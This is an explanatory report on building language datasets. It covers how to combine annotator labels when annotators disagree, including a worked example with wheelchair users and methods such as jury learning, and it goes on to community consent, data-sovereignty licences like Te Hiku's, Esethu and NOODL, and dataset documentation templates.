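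Annotators also need to be able to refuse work. Munir and colleagues argue that people should be able to turn down projects that conflict with their community's values without damaging their ratings. The same protection should cover individual comments they don't want to read. But refusals can skew the labels. If the people most hurt by an insult keep skipping it, the remaining labels will come from people it hurts less, and the insult will look milder than it is. The newspaper should count skipped comments, offer them to other people with relevant experience, and never count a skip as a "harmless" label.

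The newspaper can save the experts' time by sending them the comments they are most likely to label differently from other annotators. In the Chicago study, a simple program learned to predict such disagreements from the images after training on only 50 tweets. It scored about 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines how many disagreements it found with how many of its predictions were right. A baseline that used only the frequency of disagreements scored about 0.25. The newspaper should also send the experts some comments at random, because a program trained on past disagreements may miss a new insult.

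Finally, one group of annotators should label a random sample of perhaps 1,000 comments before they see any model output. A different group, chosen at random from the same pool, can label the same comments while seeing the model's suggestions. If the first group calls 14% abusive and the second only 9%, the suggestions are probably influencing the annotators. The newspaper should then stop showing suggestions for that label, or have annotators record their own answer before they see the suggestion and store both answers. It should measure a model's performance using only labels that annotators gave before seeing a suggestion.

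## Combining labels when annotators disagree

Even if the newspaper's annotators label every comment independently, they will disagree about some. The software has to learn from their labels, so the newspaper must choose how to combine them.

In an invented example, a reader comments under an article about a local wheelchair user, "Funny how the chair only comes out on assessment day." Ten annotators label the comment. Three of them use wheelchairs, and all three mark it hateful because they have often been accused of faking a disability to claim benefits and recognise the accusation here. One of the other seven agrees, and the remaining six see a feeble joke.

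| Method | What it assumes about truth | Result for this comment |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | There is one right answer, and most annotators will find it | Not hateful, by six to four |
| Reliability weighting | There is one right answer, and some annotators find it more often than others | Not hateful |
| Label distribution | The spread of answers is itself worth learning | 0.4 hateful |
| Model of each annotator | Each person has her own answer | Ten labels, four of them "hateful" |
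| Jury with half its seats for wheelchair users | Somebody has to choose whose answers count | About 0.57 hateful |

The jury's figure is an average that weights the two groups equally. All the wheelchair users and one in seven of the others call the comment hateful, so the result is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/7 ≈ 0.57.

Majority voting is easy to apply and explain, but *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out that it can make a dataset inconsistent by giving opposite labels to sentences with similar content. This could happen if the wheelchair users labelled one jibe about benefits and other annotators labelled a similar one.

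A distribution keeps the four dissenting labels but not who gave them. The comment would also score 0.4 if four unconnected annotators had misread it. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argue that a designer usually needs to know who disagrees and why, not only how many people do.

Perspectivism means keeping individual labels and information about who gave them. Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, describes weak and strong versions. Weak perspectivism accepts that annotators differ and may weight them unequally, but still produces one answer. Strong perspectivism allows several valid answers and keeps them all. Sirotkina recommends the weak version for factual questions, such as whether a bill has passed, and the strong version for evaluations, such as whether a remark is toxic. Using the strong version on a factual question could preserve mistakes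 as if they were points of view.

### How reliability weighting discounts a minority

Reliability weighting goes back to a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. The method starts with a provisional answer for each item, typically the majority's. It then estimates how often each annotator matches those answers, recalculates the answers with more weight on the annotators who match most often, and repeats both steps until the answers stop changing. If a few annotators click at random, this reduces their influence.

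Suppose the same ten annotators label 100 comments and agree on 80 of them. The other 20 are jibes like the one about assessment day. The wheelchair users mark all 20 hateful, and one of the other seven, in rotation, agrees with them each time. The first guess is that none of the 20 is hateful. By that guess, each wheelchair user seems to be wrong 20 times in 100, so the odds that any one of her labels is right are 4 to 1. Each of the others seems to be wrong about three times, so their odds are 34 to 1.

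A simple version of the method multiplies the odds on each side. For the assessment-day comment, that gives

34⁶ / (34 × 4³) ≈ 710,000.

The method has turned a six-to-four split into odds of 710,000 to 1 that the comment is not hateful. Further rounds change nothing because the answers and the reliability scores now support each other.

The simple method goes wrong because it assumes, without checking, that annotators make their mistakes independently. If they did, three people who each err 20% of the time would all err together on fewer than one comment in 100. Here they do so on 20 in 100, which suggests that they have noticed something in those comments.

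Fricker would call the result a credibility deficit. The formula involves no prejudice, but a manager who sees the wheelchair users' scores may conclude that these annotators are careless and stop hiring them.

The simulations in *NUTMEG* show the same effect on a larger scale. They used 150 artificial annotators, 80% in one group and 20% in another, and varied how often the groups held different opinions. As the groups diverged, majority voting and several reliability models still recovered the larger group's answers but increasingly lost the smaller group's. These models included MACE, a popular one that estimates how often each annotator is guessing. The NUTMEG model, which estimates a separate answer for each group, recovered most of both groups' answers. Its estimates of annotators' competence correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

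The simulation favours NUTMEG because everyone in a simulated group shares one true opinion, as the method assumes. With five labels per item, the method was 92% accurate for a group that made up 30% of the pool. For a group that made up 10%, it would have needed more than 15 labels per item to do as well.

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski et al., 2025) tested reliability scores on real people, using two datasets whose makers had identified spammers by other means. In one, 19 of the 123 people who rated chatbot conversations for harm were spammers. In the other, 40 of the 207 crowdworkers who answered a survey were. The researchers ranked annotators by MACE and two other scores, then removed those at the bottom. The filters often removed people who disagreed instead of spammers. Once more than about 5% of annotators had been removed, the average labels moved further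 from those of the genuine annotators. On the survey, no filter classified people more accurately than assuming that everyone was genuine.

Most of the spammers labelled much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly. An annotator who always clicks "not hateful" will often agree with the majority, so a score based on agreement could rank her above the three wheelchair users. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and found only these two with usable records of spammers, so the 5% figure is a reason to avoid heavy filtering but can't be treated as a safe limit for every project.

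### Predicting people and seating juries

A builder can instead train a model to predict each annotator's labels. In one design, a shared network processes the text and has a separate output for each annotator. In another, the model learns a short list of numbers that describes each annotator's habits, which is more practical when there are thousands of annotators. Both designs learn the habits of careless annotators as faithfully as those of thoughtful ones.

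Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, propose a compromise that needs fewer resources. They measure how often each pair of annotators agrees, group people who tend to agree into clusters, and record a separate label from each cluster. For example, eleven people who had labelled Nigerian Pidgin posts formed clusters of three, three and five. The method needs no demographic details, so the newspaper's wheelchair users might form a cluster without having to declare a disability.

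Jury learning also requires the builder to decide whose predicted answers count. The builder fills a jury's seats, usually twelve, by choosing annotator characteristics or particular annotators. For each new comment, the model predicts how every annotator in the dataset would rate it, then draws many juries that fit the description and averages each jury's ratings. The verdict is the median of these averages. The system also reports how often other juries of the same composition would have decided differently, and finds the smallest change in composition that would reverse the verdict.

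For the assessment-day comment, that change is a single seat. The average is 0.57 when wheelchair users hold six of the twelve seats and exactly 0.5 when they hold five. The result also varies between juries with the same seat allocation. If the jurors came from a large pool with the same opinions as the ten annotators, about 60% of juries with six wheelchair users would call the comment hateful by at least seven votes to five. The other 40% would tie, and the outcome would depend on the rule for ties.

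Gordon and colleagues trained their system on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five of 17,280 people. They then asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose the makeup of juries. These juries had 2.9 times the dataset's share of non-white people and 31.5 times its share of non-binary people, and they changed 14% of the classifications. On a scale from 0 to 4, the system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier.

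The 14% figure shows that the choice of jury matters, but it doesn't show that the new decisions were better. The jurors are also simulations of people who never saw the comment, although each simulation draws on labels a real person gave. Filling seats by demographic category assumes that members of a group have the relevant standpoint. Since the system can also seat specific annotators, the newspaper could choose those whose written explanations showed that they understood the comments.

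### Telling mistakes from real differences

None of these methods can tell the newspaper whether a disagreement is worth preserving. Sirotkina's taxonomy is a useful place to start. It separates disagreement that better design could resolve from disagreement that would remain:

| Source of disagreement | Example at the newspaper | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping categories | "Abusive" and "hateful" both fit | Redefine the labels |
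| Poor or missing material | Annotators cannot see the article | Show more context |
| Task design | There is no "unsure" button | Redesign the task |
| Reliability, where an answer can be checked | Someone misses that a comment names a private person | Weight annotators by accuracy |
| Judgements shaped by social position (irreducible) | Wheelchair users see an insult in a joke | Keep the full range of labels |

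Sirotkina describes the boundary as a continuum and says one item can involve both kinds. The last category also combines differences in values with differences in knowledge. Some of the six annotators who saw a joke may not know what an assessment is, and might change their minds if a colleague explained it. Systematic differences also don't always deserve respect. *NUTMEG* cites a finding that conservative annotators were less likely to rate anti-black language as toxic. That is a stable pattern tied to identity, but a filter for racist abuse need not give their ratings equal weight.

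The cheapest check is to ask annotators the same questions again. *Beyond Consensus* cites research that found annotators contradict themselves about 25% of the time. The newspaper could show each annotator 20 earlier comments a few weeks later. Someone choosing at random between two labels would match her own earlier answers on about ten. But someone who always clicks "not hateful" would match on all 20, so the newspaper still needs its questions with obvious answers. *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* (2019) distinguishes between spammers, people who make occasional mistakes, and people who interpret a text differently, and recommends removing only the first two.

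Clearer instructions will settle some disputes. If annotators stop disagreeing once the guidelines cover quoted insults, the old guidelines were probably the problem. But instructions can also hide a real difference. If the newspaper told annotators to mark only comments that contain a listed slur, all ten would label the assessment-day comment acceptable. The newspaper should therefore ask the dissenters whether a new rule still lets them report what they saw.

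Written reasons help to separate a misreading from an insight. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset in which four annotators labelled 500 items for whether one sentence follows from another, and explained their choices. All four then judged whether each label and explanation was valid. The newspaper could do the same with disputed comments. An annotator who thought the chair was office furniture will probably withdraw her label when she reads the others' reasons, while one who recognised a common accusation will keep hers.

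Finally, the newspaper can look for patterns tied to annotators' experience. If four "hateful" labels fell at random among ten annotators, all three wheelchair users would be among the four about one time in 30. One such comment is weak evidence, because 600 comments with a six-to-four split would produce about 20 of them by chance. If the pattern appears often on jibes about benefits and rarely on other subjects, chance is a poor explanation.

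### Before, during and after labelling

Fazelpour and Fleisher divide decisions about disagreement into three stages: antecedent, process and outcomes. At the antecedent stage, before labeling begins, the builder asks whether disagreement could be informative and whose perspectives the task needs. Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that disagreement matters for more than subjective tasks, contrary to the common view. Doctors who label clinical records also disagree in informative ways. Even when a record has a single correct label, the majority may get it wrong because only the dissenting doctor noticed a symptom.

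The process stage concerns how annotators work together. Projects usually keep them apart and ask only for labels, so they can't learn from each other. Discussing all 20,000 comments would be slow, but Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest two ways to make this more manageable. The builder can control who sees whose opinions and have people share their reasons as well as their labels. For each disputed comment, the newspaper might show the wheelchair users' explanations to two other annotators. As with a model's suggestions, the newspaper should collect everyone's own label first and keep both the original and revised labels.

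At the outcomes stage, the builder decides what to learn from any remaining disagreement and what to tell users about it. Fazelpour and Fleisher treat disagreement as higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how far to trust other evidence. Gordon and colleagues cite a toxicity classifier that scored 0.95 on the usual measure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.73 when the test properly accounted for annotators outside the majority. A newspaper that knew only the first figure would trust the classifier too much.

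A good decision at one stage can't make up for a bad one earlier. If nobody recruits a wheelchair user, all ten annotators will agree that the comment is a joke, and even careful records of their labels will contain no disagreement.

### What the newer methods gain

*Dealing with Disagreements* found that a model with a separate output for each annotator matched or outperformed the baseline models on seven subjective tasks. Belay and colleagues tested their clusters on 40 datasets in 18 languages and report better results than either majority voting or modelling every annotator. However, they scored every method against majority-vote labels. Their results therefore show that information about dissent can help a model predict the majority label, but give little evidence of whether the model represents the minority.

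*NUTMEG* avoided this problem by comparing predictions with the full range of labels in each demographic group. Models trained on its labels predicted judgements of politeness better than the alternatives did, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness.

Leonardelli and colleagues organised a 2025 competition in which teams predicted individual annotators' labels on four datasets. The table compares the best system with a baseline that always gives the most common label. For the sarcasm and paraphrase datasets, the error is the average distance between the predicted rating and the annotator's actual rating, as a share of the scale. For the other two, it is the share of wrong labels.

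| Task | Annotators | Best system's error | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| How sarcastic a reply is | 872 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Whether a reply is ironic | 506 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| How close two questions are in meaning | 4 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 4 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

On the irony dataset, only the winning team did significantly better than the baseline. The organisers suspect that the dataset had too many annotators, but the sarcasm dataset had more, and four teams beat the baseline there. The irony posts were in nine languages, which may have made the task harder. On the two datasets with four annotators, the three best systems all used the annotators' written explanations, which is another reason to collect them.

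Adding examples of an annotator's earlier labels greatly improved the winning system, while adding her demographic details made almost no difference. But another team found that nationality and ethnicity helped its smaller model. *Beyond Consensus* finds that the most successful methods share some information between annotators while allowing for individual differences. Every annotator in the competition's test data also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well such systems would predict the views of a new annotator, let alone those of the newspaper's readers.

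Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, ran 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets and found that the models were worse at predicting annotators who disagreed more with others. For each standard deviation increase in disagreement, the squared error rose by about 2.5% of its maximum. This modest effect persisted when the researchers left out any one family of algorithms. The models did not do significantly better on annotators who had supplied more labels.

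This is a problem for methods meant to preserve dissent, including jury learning, because a jury may include the people whose votes the model predicts worst. Some of them may be hard to predict because they are careless, and the study can't distinguish them from people who sincerely disagree. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that builders who want accurate models should write guidelines that increase agreement. But a rule that counts only listed slurs would also increase agreement, while excluding other language that some annotators may object to.

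### Choosing whose judgement governs

The newspaper's software must either publish the comment or send it to a moderator, so an engineer might object that preserving annotators' disagreement only delays the vote.

Waiting to combine the labels is useful, because a newspaper that has kept them can apply different rules for different purposes and change them later. Majority voting also takes sides, since it decides whose judgement prevails. Belay and colleagues describe an explicit choice of this kind in AfriHate, a collection of hate speech datasets in African languages. When four annotators split evenly, its makers gave the "hate" label priority. Because the rule is explicit, people can object to it, for example by arguing that it removes too many harmless posts.

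The newspaper has to justify its choice of rule by what the labels are for, because better measurements won't settle which rule is right. *Beyond Consensus* notes that most fairness tests of these models report gaps between groups without defining a fair outcome. If a "hateful" label only sends a comment to a moderator, a mistake wastes a few minutes, and there is a good case for giving wheelchair users half the seats when the question is whether a remark demeans them. If the label bans the commenter, the newspaper should require stronger agreement and a human decision. If the question is whether the comment breaks a written rule, moderators who know the rule should decide.

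Giving a group half the seats does not give it a veto over criticism of the group. If one of the three wheelchair users had seen only a joke, the jury's average would have fallen from 0.57 to 0.40. Such a large change from one person's label is also a reason to consult more than three wheelchair users before relying on the result.

Gordon and colleagues make practitioners responsible for choosing the jury, but a practitioner could choose jurors who will give the verdicts she wants. The newspaper should publish the jury's composition, the reasons for it and the rule for ties, and let commenters and the people they write about challenge them. When changing one seat would reverse a verdict, as it would for the assessment-day comment, an editor should read the comment herself.

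## Consent, ownership and shared benefits

Once a dataset is ready, its builder has to decide who may use it and on what terms. Suppose a university records 40 people from the fishing village described earlier explaining which reef fish become poisonous after a storm and where to catch safe ones. All 40 sign a clear consent form and receive fair pay. The university releases the recordings under an open licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt them, usually if they credit the source. A company then uses the recordings to build a paid app for charter boats, and visitors start fishing the village's best reefs.

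Nobody has broken a promise or a law, but the villagers hold this knowledge in common, so those who stayed away from the recordings had as much at stake as those who took part. One woman could not have protected the knowledge by refusing, because her cousin could describe the same reefs. In The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*, an interviewee named Shedlock calls individual ownership of data a "very Pākehā" (white New Zealander) idea and says information about a family or tribe is inherently collective.

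A stricter licence would solve only part of the problem. *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025) defines a licence as permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. Copyright generally protects a recording but not the facts in it, such as which fish are poisonous, so someone who writes down those facts in her own words may not need a licence. Contracts and confidentiality agreements can protect more, but mainly against people who have agreed to them.

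### CARE and data sovereignty

Researchers who share data often follow the FAIR principles, which call for data to be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The village recordings could meet all four while the villagers had no control over them. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network that promotes Indigenous control of data, published the CARE principles in 2019 to address this gap:

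- **Collective benefit:** the community as a whole should gain from the data. Paying 40 speakers for their time would not be enough.
- **Authority to control:** the community should govern data about its people, lands and knowledge.
- **Responsibility:** those who use the data should support the community's language and skills, and account for how they do so.
- **Ethics:** the community's own view of harm and benefit should guide decisions, including decisions about future uses.

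Authority to control is close to data sovereignty, a community's authority over how others collect, use and share data from or about it. Including data "about" the community makes this authority very broad. Okorie and Omino's definition of an African dataset, adapted from a Māori one, includes data about African resources and environments. By a similar definition, a satellite image of the reef would be village data even though no villager made it.

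Sovereignty in this sense can't reasonably include a veto over every fact. A journalist shouldn't need a council's permission to report that the council misspent money. The case for a veto is much stronger for knowledge that people shared in confidence, or that outsiders could use against them. CARE doesn't rank its principles or resolve such conflicts, so a dataset builder still has to work out who has authority over which material.

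### Te Hiku Media as guardian

Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster that refused to sell its recordings, has tried to put this authority into practice. It is a charity founded in 1990 that belongs collectively to five tribes in the far north, according to a media release carried by RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster. The Spinoff reports that Te Hiku Media's archive includes about 1,000 hours of Māori speech and that contributors keep ownership of their material.

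Te Hiku Media calls itself the *kaitiaki*, or guardian, of this material, and its terms are known as the Kaitiakitanga licence. In the version for Papa Reo, its language technology platform, Te Hiku argues that colonisation has held back Māori innovation and that simply opening up its data and tools would allow digital colonisation.

The terms vary by product. For the pronunciation app Rongo, Te Hiku Media promises to use people's recordings only in ways that fit the licence's values and help to revive the language. It also forbids people to use another tool, Kaituhi, to build Māori datasets or language models. Kukutai (2024) reports that the terms of the Papa Reo API, which lets other programs use Te Hiku's software over the internet, include a similar ban and also prohibit surveillance and tracking. Without such a rule, a company could run thousands of hours of radio through Te Hiku's speech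 recogniser and train a competing system on the transcripts. Offering a service also makes enforcement easier, because Te Hiku can cut off a user who breaks the rules but could not take back a downloaded dataset.

Te Hiku calls the Kaitiakitanga License a "living license" and reserves the right to change it. That helps it respond to new uses, but partners can't be sure that their current permission will last. Te Hiku also gives priority to helping Indigenous communities and people who support them in reviving their languages, according to its page *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License*.

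Whoever controls the data also influences what counts as good Māori. In *Maori led program shows how AI can keep Indigenous languages alive*, Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, told NIRS News that one aim is to remove the influence of English, including on pronunciation. Some younger speakers may find that the software treats the way they talk as a mistake. They can at least complain to an organisation that Māori tribes own, which they could not do if a foreign company ran the software.

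Harley (2025) reports in *Teaching the machines to speak* that Jones was still making the case for Indigenous control of data at a business forum in Melbourne in late 2025. Government funding for Papa Reo began in 2020 and was due to last seven years, so it should run out around 2027. A guardian that refuses to sell its data needs other income to pay its engineers.

### Four sets of terms

Te Hiku wrote its licence for its own tools and recordings. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu et al., 2025) presents a licence that other language communities could adopt, first applied to ten hours of isiXhosa speech from South Africa. Okorie and Omino helped to create the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) for African datasets. On the Mozilla Data Collective platform, providers choose their own terms. *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye et al., 2025) instead uses a standard open licence, Creative Commons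 CC BY 4.0, for its 3,000 hours of speech in seven South African languages, and adds guidance on ethical use.

| Terms | Who may use the data | Who pays | Where the money goes | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esethu | Anyone, for non-commercial work; businesses need a separate licence | Businesses that do not count as African | New datasets in isiXhosa or, if the partners agree, another African language | The organisations that license the dataset |
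| NOODL | Anyone, on terms that depend on the user's country | Users in high-income countries, in money or another benefit | The dataset's provider | The provider |
| Mozilla Data Collective | Anyone the provider's licence allows | Users, if the provider sets a price | The provider, which receives the whole licence fee | The provider; Mozilla can close a user's account |
| Swivuriso | Anyone, including businesses | Nobody | There are no fees | The dataset's makers |

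Both African licences favour local users, but local users proved hard to define in both. Rajab and colleagues count a company as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if it operates elsewhere but its largest shareholding is African. NOODL gives easier terms to users in any country that the World Bank does not class as high-income. Tarkowski (2026), in *An experiment in equitable data licensing*, points out that this includes China, home to some of the largest AI companies. CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* describes a grace period that would give Chinese companies five more years to comply if China became a high-income country. A Kenyan student living in London, however, might have to provide a benefit before using recordings of her grandmother's language.

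NOODL's supporters give conflicting accounts of its commercial terms. Okorie and Omino, and also CIPIT, say that users in Africa and other developing countries may sell products made from the data only outside those countries. Tarkowski finds no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text, and says the licence relies on benefits from users in rich countries. If the first account is right, a Kenyan company can't sell a speech app made from the data to Kenyan schools, although the licence was meant to help such companies. Dataset builders should ask a lawyer which account is correct before adopting NOODL.

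**Where the money goes.** Esethu has the clearest rule, since its commercial agreement reserves all proceeds for making more datasets. The community's benefit is therefore mainly paid work and better technology, with no royalties for the eight original speakers. Rajab and colleagues project that reinvested fees could expand the dataset from 10 hours to 893 in a year. They assume monthly revenue that starts at 1% of the original cost and grows by 20% each quarter. But that adds up to only

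3 × (1% + 1.2% + 1.44% + 1.728%) ≈ 16%

of the original cost over the year, enough for fewer than two extra hours at the original price. To reach 893 hours, the cost per hour would have to fall more than 500-fold. The rule may still be a good one, but this projection is not a reason to expect rapid growth.

Under the rates announced by the Mozilla Foundation (2026), a provider that charges $1,000 for a dataset on Mozilla's platform receives the full amount, and the user pays the platform another $50. Paid datasets launched on 30 July, according to Digital Humanities Now's *Resource*. If the provider is a university, the speakers' share depends on their agreement with the university.

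Mozilla Data Collective's *Data Provider Terms of Use* (2025) require the provider to enforce its own licence, and Mozilla has no duty to monitor users. The provider also guarantees that it has all necessary consents and agrees to cover Mozilla's costs if a dispute with a user leads to claims against Mozilla. A large university can take on that risk, but a village association might be risking more than it could earn. Mozilla also becomes the exclusive host of any dataset it stores, unless the provider opts out. These terms date from before the Data Collective became a separate British company in 2026, so providers should check for a newer version.

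Swivuriso's ethical use statement restricts voice cloning, but its CC BY 4.0 license permits use for any purpose and bars additional restrictions, so the statement may be only a request. Privacy law might help a speaker whose voice is cloned, depending on where she lives.

### What openness gives and what it costs

The Swivuriso dataset is a good example of what open data can do for smaller languages. Training on it cut the error rate of a version of OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper on Xitsonga from 190% to 12%. (The rate can exceed 100% because the system adds words that nobody said.) Any student can download the data without asking permission and try to improve on this result. Marivate and colleagues note that many researchers in poorer countries struggle to get access to restricted datasets.

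The recordings improved the model, and 500 hours of Xitsonga under a restricted licence would have improved it just as much. The licence determines who can train a model on the recordings and what they can do with the result. It also affects whether people can combine datasets. NOODL and the research version of Esethu both require adaptations to carry the same or similar terms, so someone who merged datasets under these two licences might be unable to satisfy both, and so unable to publish the result.

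Okorie and Omino argue against unrestricted licences with a fictional story based on their conversations with African researchers and entrepreneurs. Four colleagues and their collaborators create a dataset covering 20 African languages, and their funder applies CC0, which waives as many rights as the law allows. A global company uses the data to build a translation tool, then charges more than local schools and start-ups can afford.

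In the story, the company has not taken the dataset away, and the dataset's creators can still build a cheaper tool. Tarkowski answers that a company with more computers, money and staff will reach the market first, leaving little room for a local competitor. This is plausible, but it depends on whether anyone local would have built the tool. If nobody would have, a fee might leave the language with no tool.

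Okorie and Omino also draw on a 2022 ruling by South Africa's Constitutional Court, which held that copyright law cannot treat blind readers as though they had the same access to books as everyone else. They argue by analogy that a licence should not treat a Nairobi start-up like a global company. The analogy is imperfect because the ruling removed a barrier for the disadvantaged group, while NOODL mainly adds one for the advantaged group. Charging an American company does not give a Kenyan company access to computers unless the American company provides that access as its benefit, which NOODL allows.

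Licence conditions can sometimes lead to more sharing, because without them a community may keep its data private. Rajab and colleagues describe a project that collected more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect of Oshiwambo, with English translations. Its makers did not release them because they could find no African-centred licence that would benefit the people who created the data.

Many people in this debate see merit in both approaches. Okorie co-designed NOODL and co-authored *Swivuriso*, and Vukosi Marivate has worked on NOODL, Esethu and Swivuriso. Creative Commons, which wrote the most popular open licences, reports in *CC Licenses, Data Governance, and the African Context* that participants in its discussions worried about CC BY and CC0 enabling extraction. Among contributors to Common Voice, Mozilla's volunteer speech project, some communities still prefer fully open licences,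 while others want more transparency, control or payment, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

The restricted licences have little track record. Rajab and colleagues give only projections of income, and Tarkowski found just one dataset using NOODL as of April 2026. Tarkowski's report is sympathetic to NOODL, and the Mozilla Foundation, which commissioned the report, runs projects that supported the licence's development.

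### Who may sign

About eight million people speak isiXhosa as their first language, and nobody can sign a licence on behalf of them all. The dataset that uses NOODL includes Dholuo, which has about five million speakers in Kenya. People who had helped create the dataset chose its licence in workshops. Their contribution gave them a good claim to decide about their own recordings, but not about everything anyone might record in Dholuo. A signatory should therefore sign only for a named collection, not for the whole language.

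A representative's legal authority to sign may not be enough to establish a community's consent. A university's lawyer might accept the signature of the fishing village's chairman, even if half the village thinks he speaks only for his own family. Before asking for a signature, the university should find out how the village makes other decisions about shared property, such as when to close a reef. It should also ask whose knowledge the chairman would be signing away. If women gather shellfish and only men sit on the council, the council's approval is weak evidence that the women agree.

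NOODL includes a "split sheet" where contributors record what they each did and agree on percentages. The sheet helps with giving credit and dividing money, but it doesn't settle who makes decisions about the data, since someone who recorded 2% of the hours may have revealed the most sensitive fact in the collection.

Suppose 30 of the 40 speakers want to allow commercial use and ten object. The village could offer businesses a version of the dataset with only the 30 consenting speakers. This works for ordinary conversation, but if the 30 describe reefs that the other ten depend on, leaving out the ten's own speech doesn't protect their interest in those reefs. The village should hold back those passages until the people who stand to lose from their release agree.

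### What withdrawal can still achieve

Consent forms often promise that people can withdraw at any time. If one of the 40 speakers withdraws after two years, the university can delete her files and stop new downloads. But CC BY is irrevocable, so anyone who already has a copy can keep using it. NOODL also gives users in developing countries an irrevocable licence. A user who breaks its terms loses the licence automatically, but can get it back by correcting the violation within 30 days.

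Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Use* (2025) require users to delete any datasets if Mozilla closes their accounts, subject to the provider's licence. A provider that also wants users to delete one speaker's recordings on request should include that requirement in the licence.

Deleting a recording does not change a model already trained on it. The developer could retrain the model without the recording, but this can be extremely expensive for a large model. Engineers have developed cheaper "unlearning" methods, but it is difficult to prove that they have removed everything. Even a perfect method would leave information about the reefs in the model if 39 other people had described them. Outsiders often can't tell whether a developer trained a model on the recording, which makes any restriction on training hard to enforce.

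Withdrawal also shrinks some datasets more than others. In the isiXhosa dataset, four people recorded all 7 hours and 47 minutes of the training portion, so if one of them withdrew, about a quarter of it would be lost. One speaker's withdrawal from Swivuriso would remove about one hour out of 3,000. The builder of a small dataset has a stronger motive to discourage withdrawals, so someone else should handle the requests. The builder also has to keep a secure record of who made each recording, because the right files would be impossible to find if the recordings were completely anonymous.

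An honest consent form would give people a date before which they can remove everything they contributed. After that date, the builder can still leave their recordings out of later versions, notify known users and enforce any deletion terms. The form should say plainly that models already trained on the recordings may not change.

### Choosing terms for the village recordings

The university should first sort the material by what its release could reveal. Greetings and stories that everyone tells could carry an open licence. Warnings about poisonous fish might save lives elsewhere, which is a good reason to share them freely if the village agrees. The locations of the best reefs should probably stay private. Okorie and Omino describe a similar danger for African farmers, whose land could be at risk if a training dataset exposed its boundaries.

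The village then needs a steward, either a person or a committee, with a deputy, a budget and a fixed term of office. The agreement should state which decisions the steward can make alone and how villagers can overrule or replace the steward. Marivate warns that such arrangements take time and trust to build, which limits how fast datasets can grow. The university should allow for this in its schedule.

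The university should also read the funder's conditions before accepting a grant. Tarkowski relays Okorie's complaint that funders commonly require data to be released under CC0. If the university has already promised an open release, it can't honestly ask the villagers to choose the terms.

The steward can test a draft licence on a few imaginary users, such as a student in the capital, a villager's daughter who lives abroad, a local start-up and a foreign AI company. If the terms would produce the wrong result for any of them, the steward should revise the licence before anyone signs it.

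Licence fees should bring in more than they cost to collect. If the village expects to sell two licences a year at $2,000 each, but handling requests and checking on users would cost $5,000 a year, it would lose $1,000 a year. It might do better to ask each company to train two villagers or provide its app free to local boats. Whatever the benefit, the contract should state the amount, the due date and who receives it.

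Finally, the steward has to choose how people get access to the data. Mozilla's platform lets providers review each request before allowing a download. For the most sensitive recordings, the university could follow Te Hiku's example and offer a service built on the recordings without releasing them. This gives the village more control but makes it harder for outside researchers to find mistakes in the recordings.

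### When the terms exist only on paper

A missing steward is the easiest failure to detect, because anyone can write to the contact address and ask for permission to use the data in a product. If nobody replies, or the only person who does is a researcher whose grant has ended, the community has no practical way to control how the data is used.

Unpaid benefits are hard to spot because the community may not know what it is owed. The steward should publish a yearly list of licences granted, payments due and payments received. An empty list may mean that nobody wanted the data, or that companies used it without asking. Searching for products and research papers that mention the language may help show which.

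Terms can also get lost when people pass the data on. Someone might merge the village recordings with 50 other collections and label the whole set "CC BY", and later users would not see the original conditions. The steward should include the licence in every download and search the main hosting sites for copies a few times a year. Authorised copies can lose their conditions too. Swivuriso, for example, is available from GitHub, Hugging Face and Zenodo, so its makers need to check that the statement on voice cloning appears on all three.

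## Documenting and auditing the dataset

A licence sets out what people may do with a dataset, but to judge whether it suits their purpose, they also need to know where the text came from, what the builders deleted and how they settled disagreements. Researchers have often left out far more basic facts, such as which language they studied. Bender and Friedman, in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, cite surveys of papers from two conferences, held in 2009 and 2015, in which between 33% and 81% of the papers did not name the language, which always appeared to be English.

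### What the standard templates record

In 2018 Bender and Friedman proposed the data statement, a description of a language dataset's texts, speakers and annotators. It helps users judge where a system built on the data is likely to work and which biases it may have. *Data Statements* (McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman, 2024) expanded the template to 15 elements, adding some on preprocessing, limitations and ethical review. The revision drew on a three-day online workshop in 2020 with 38 practitioners from 16 countries, most of whom brought a dataset to document. Participants interviewed one another about their datasets, and the researchers found that an outsider's questions drew out useful detail. The workshop recruited dataset makers but did not recruit the people whose words the datasets contain.

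*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) models its documentation on the sheet that comes with every electronic component and lists its characteristics and recommended uses. The questions range from why someone created the dataset to who will maintain it. Builders have to say whether people consented, how they can withdraw consent, and whether the raw data still exists. An early version put the legal and ethical questions in their own section, but product teams tended to avoid them, so Gebru and colleagues spread them across the other sections. On lawyers' advice, they also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for the relevant facts instead.

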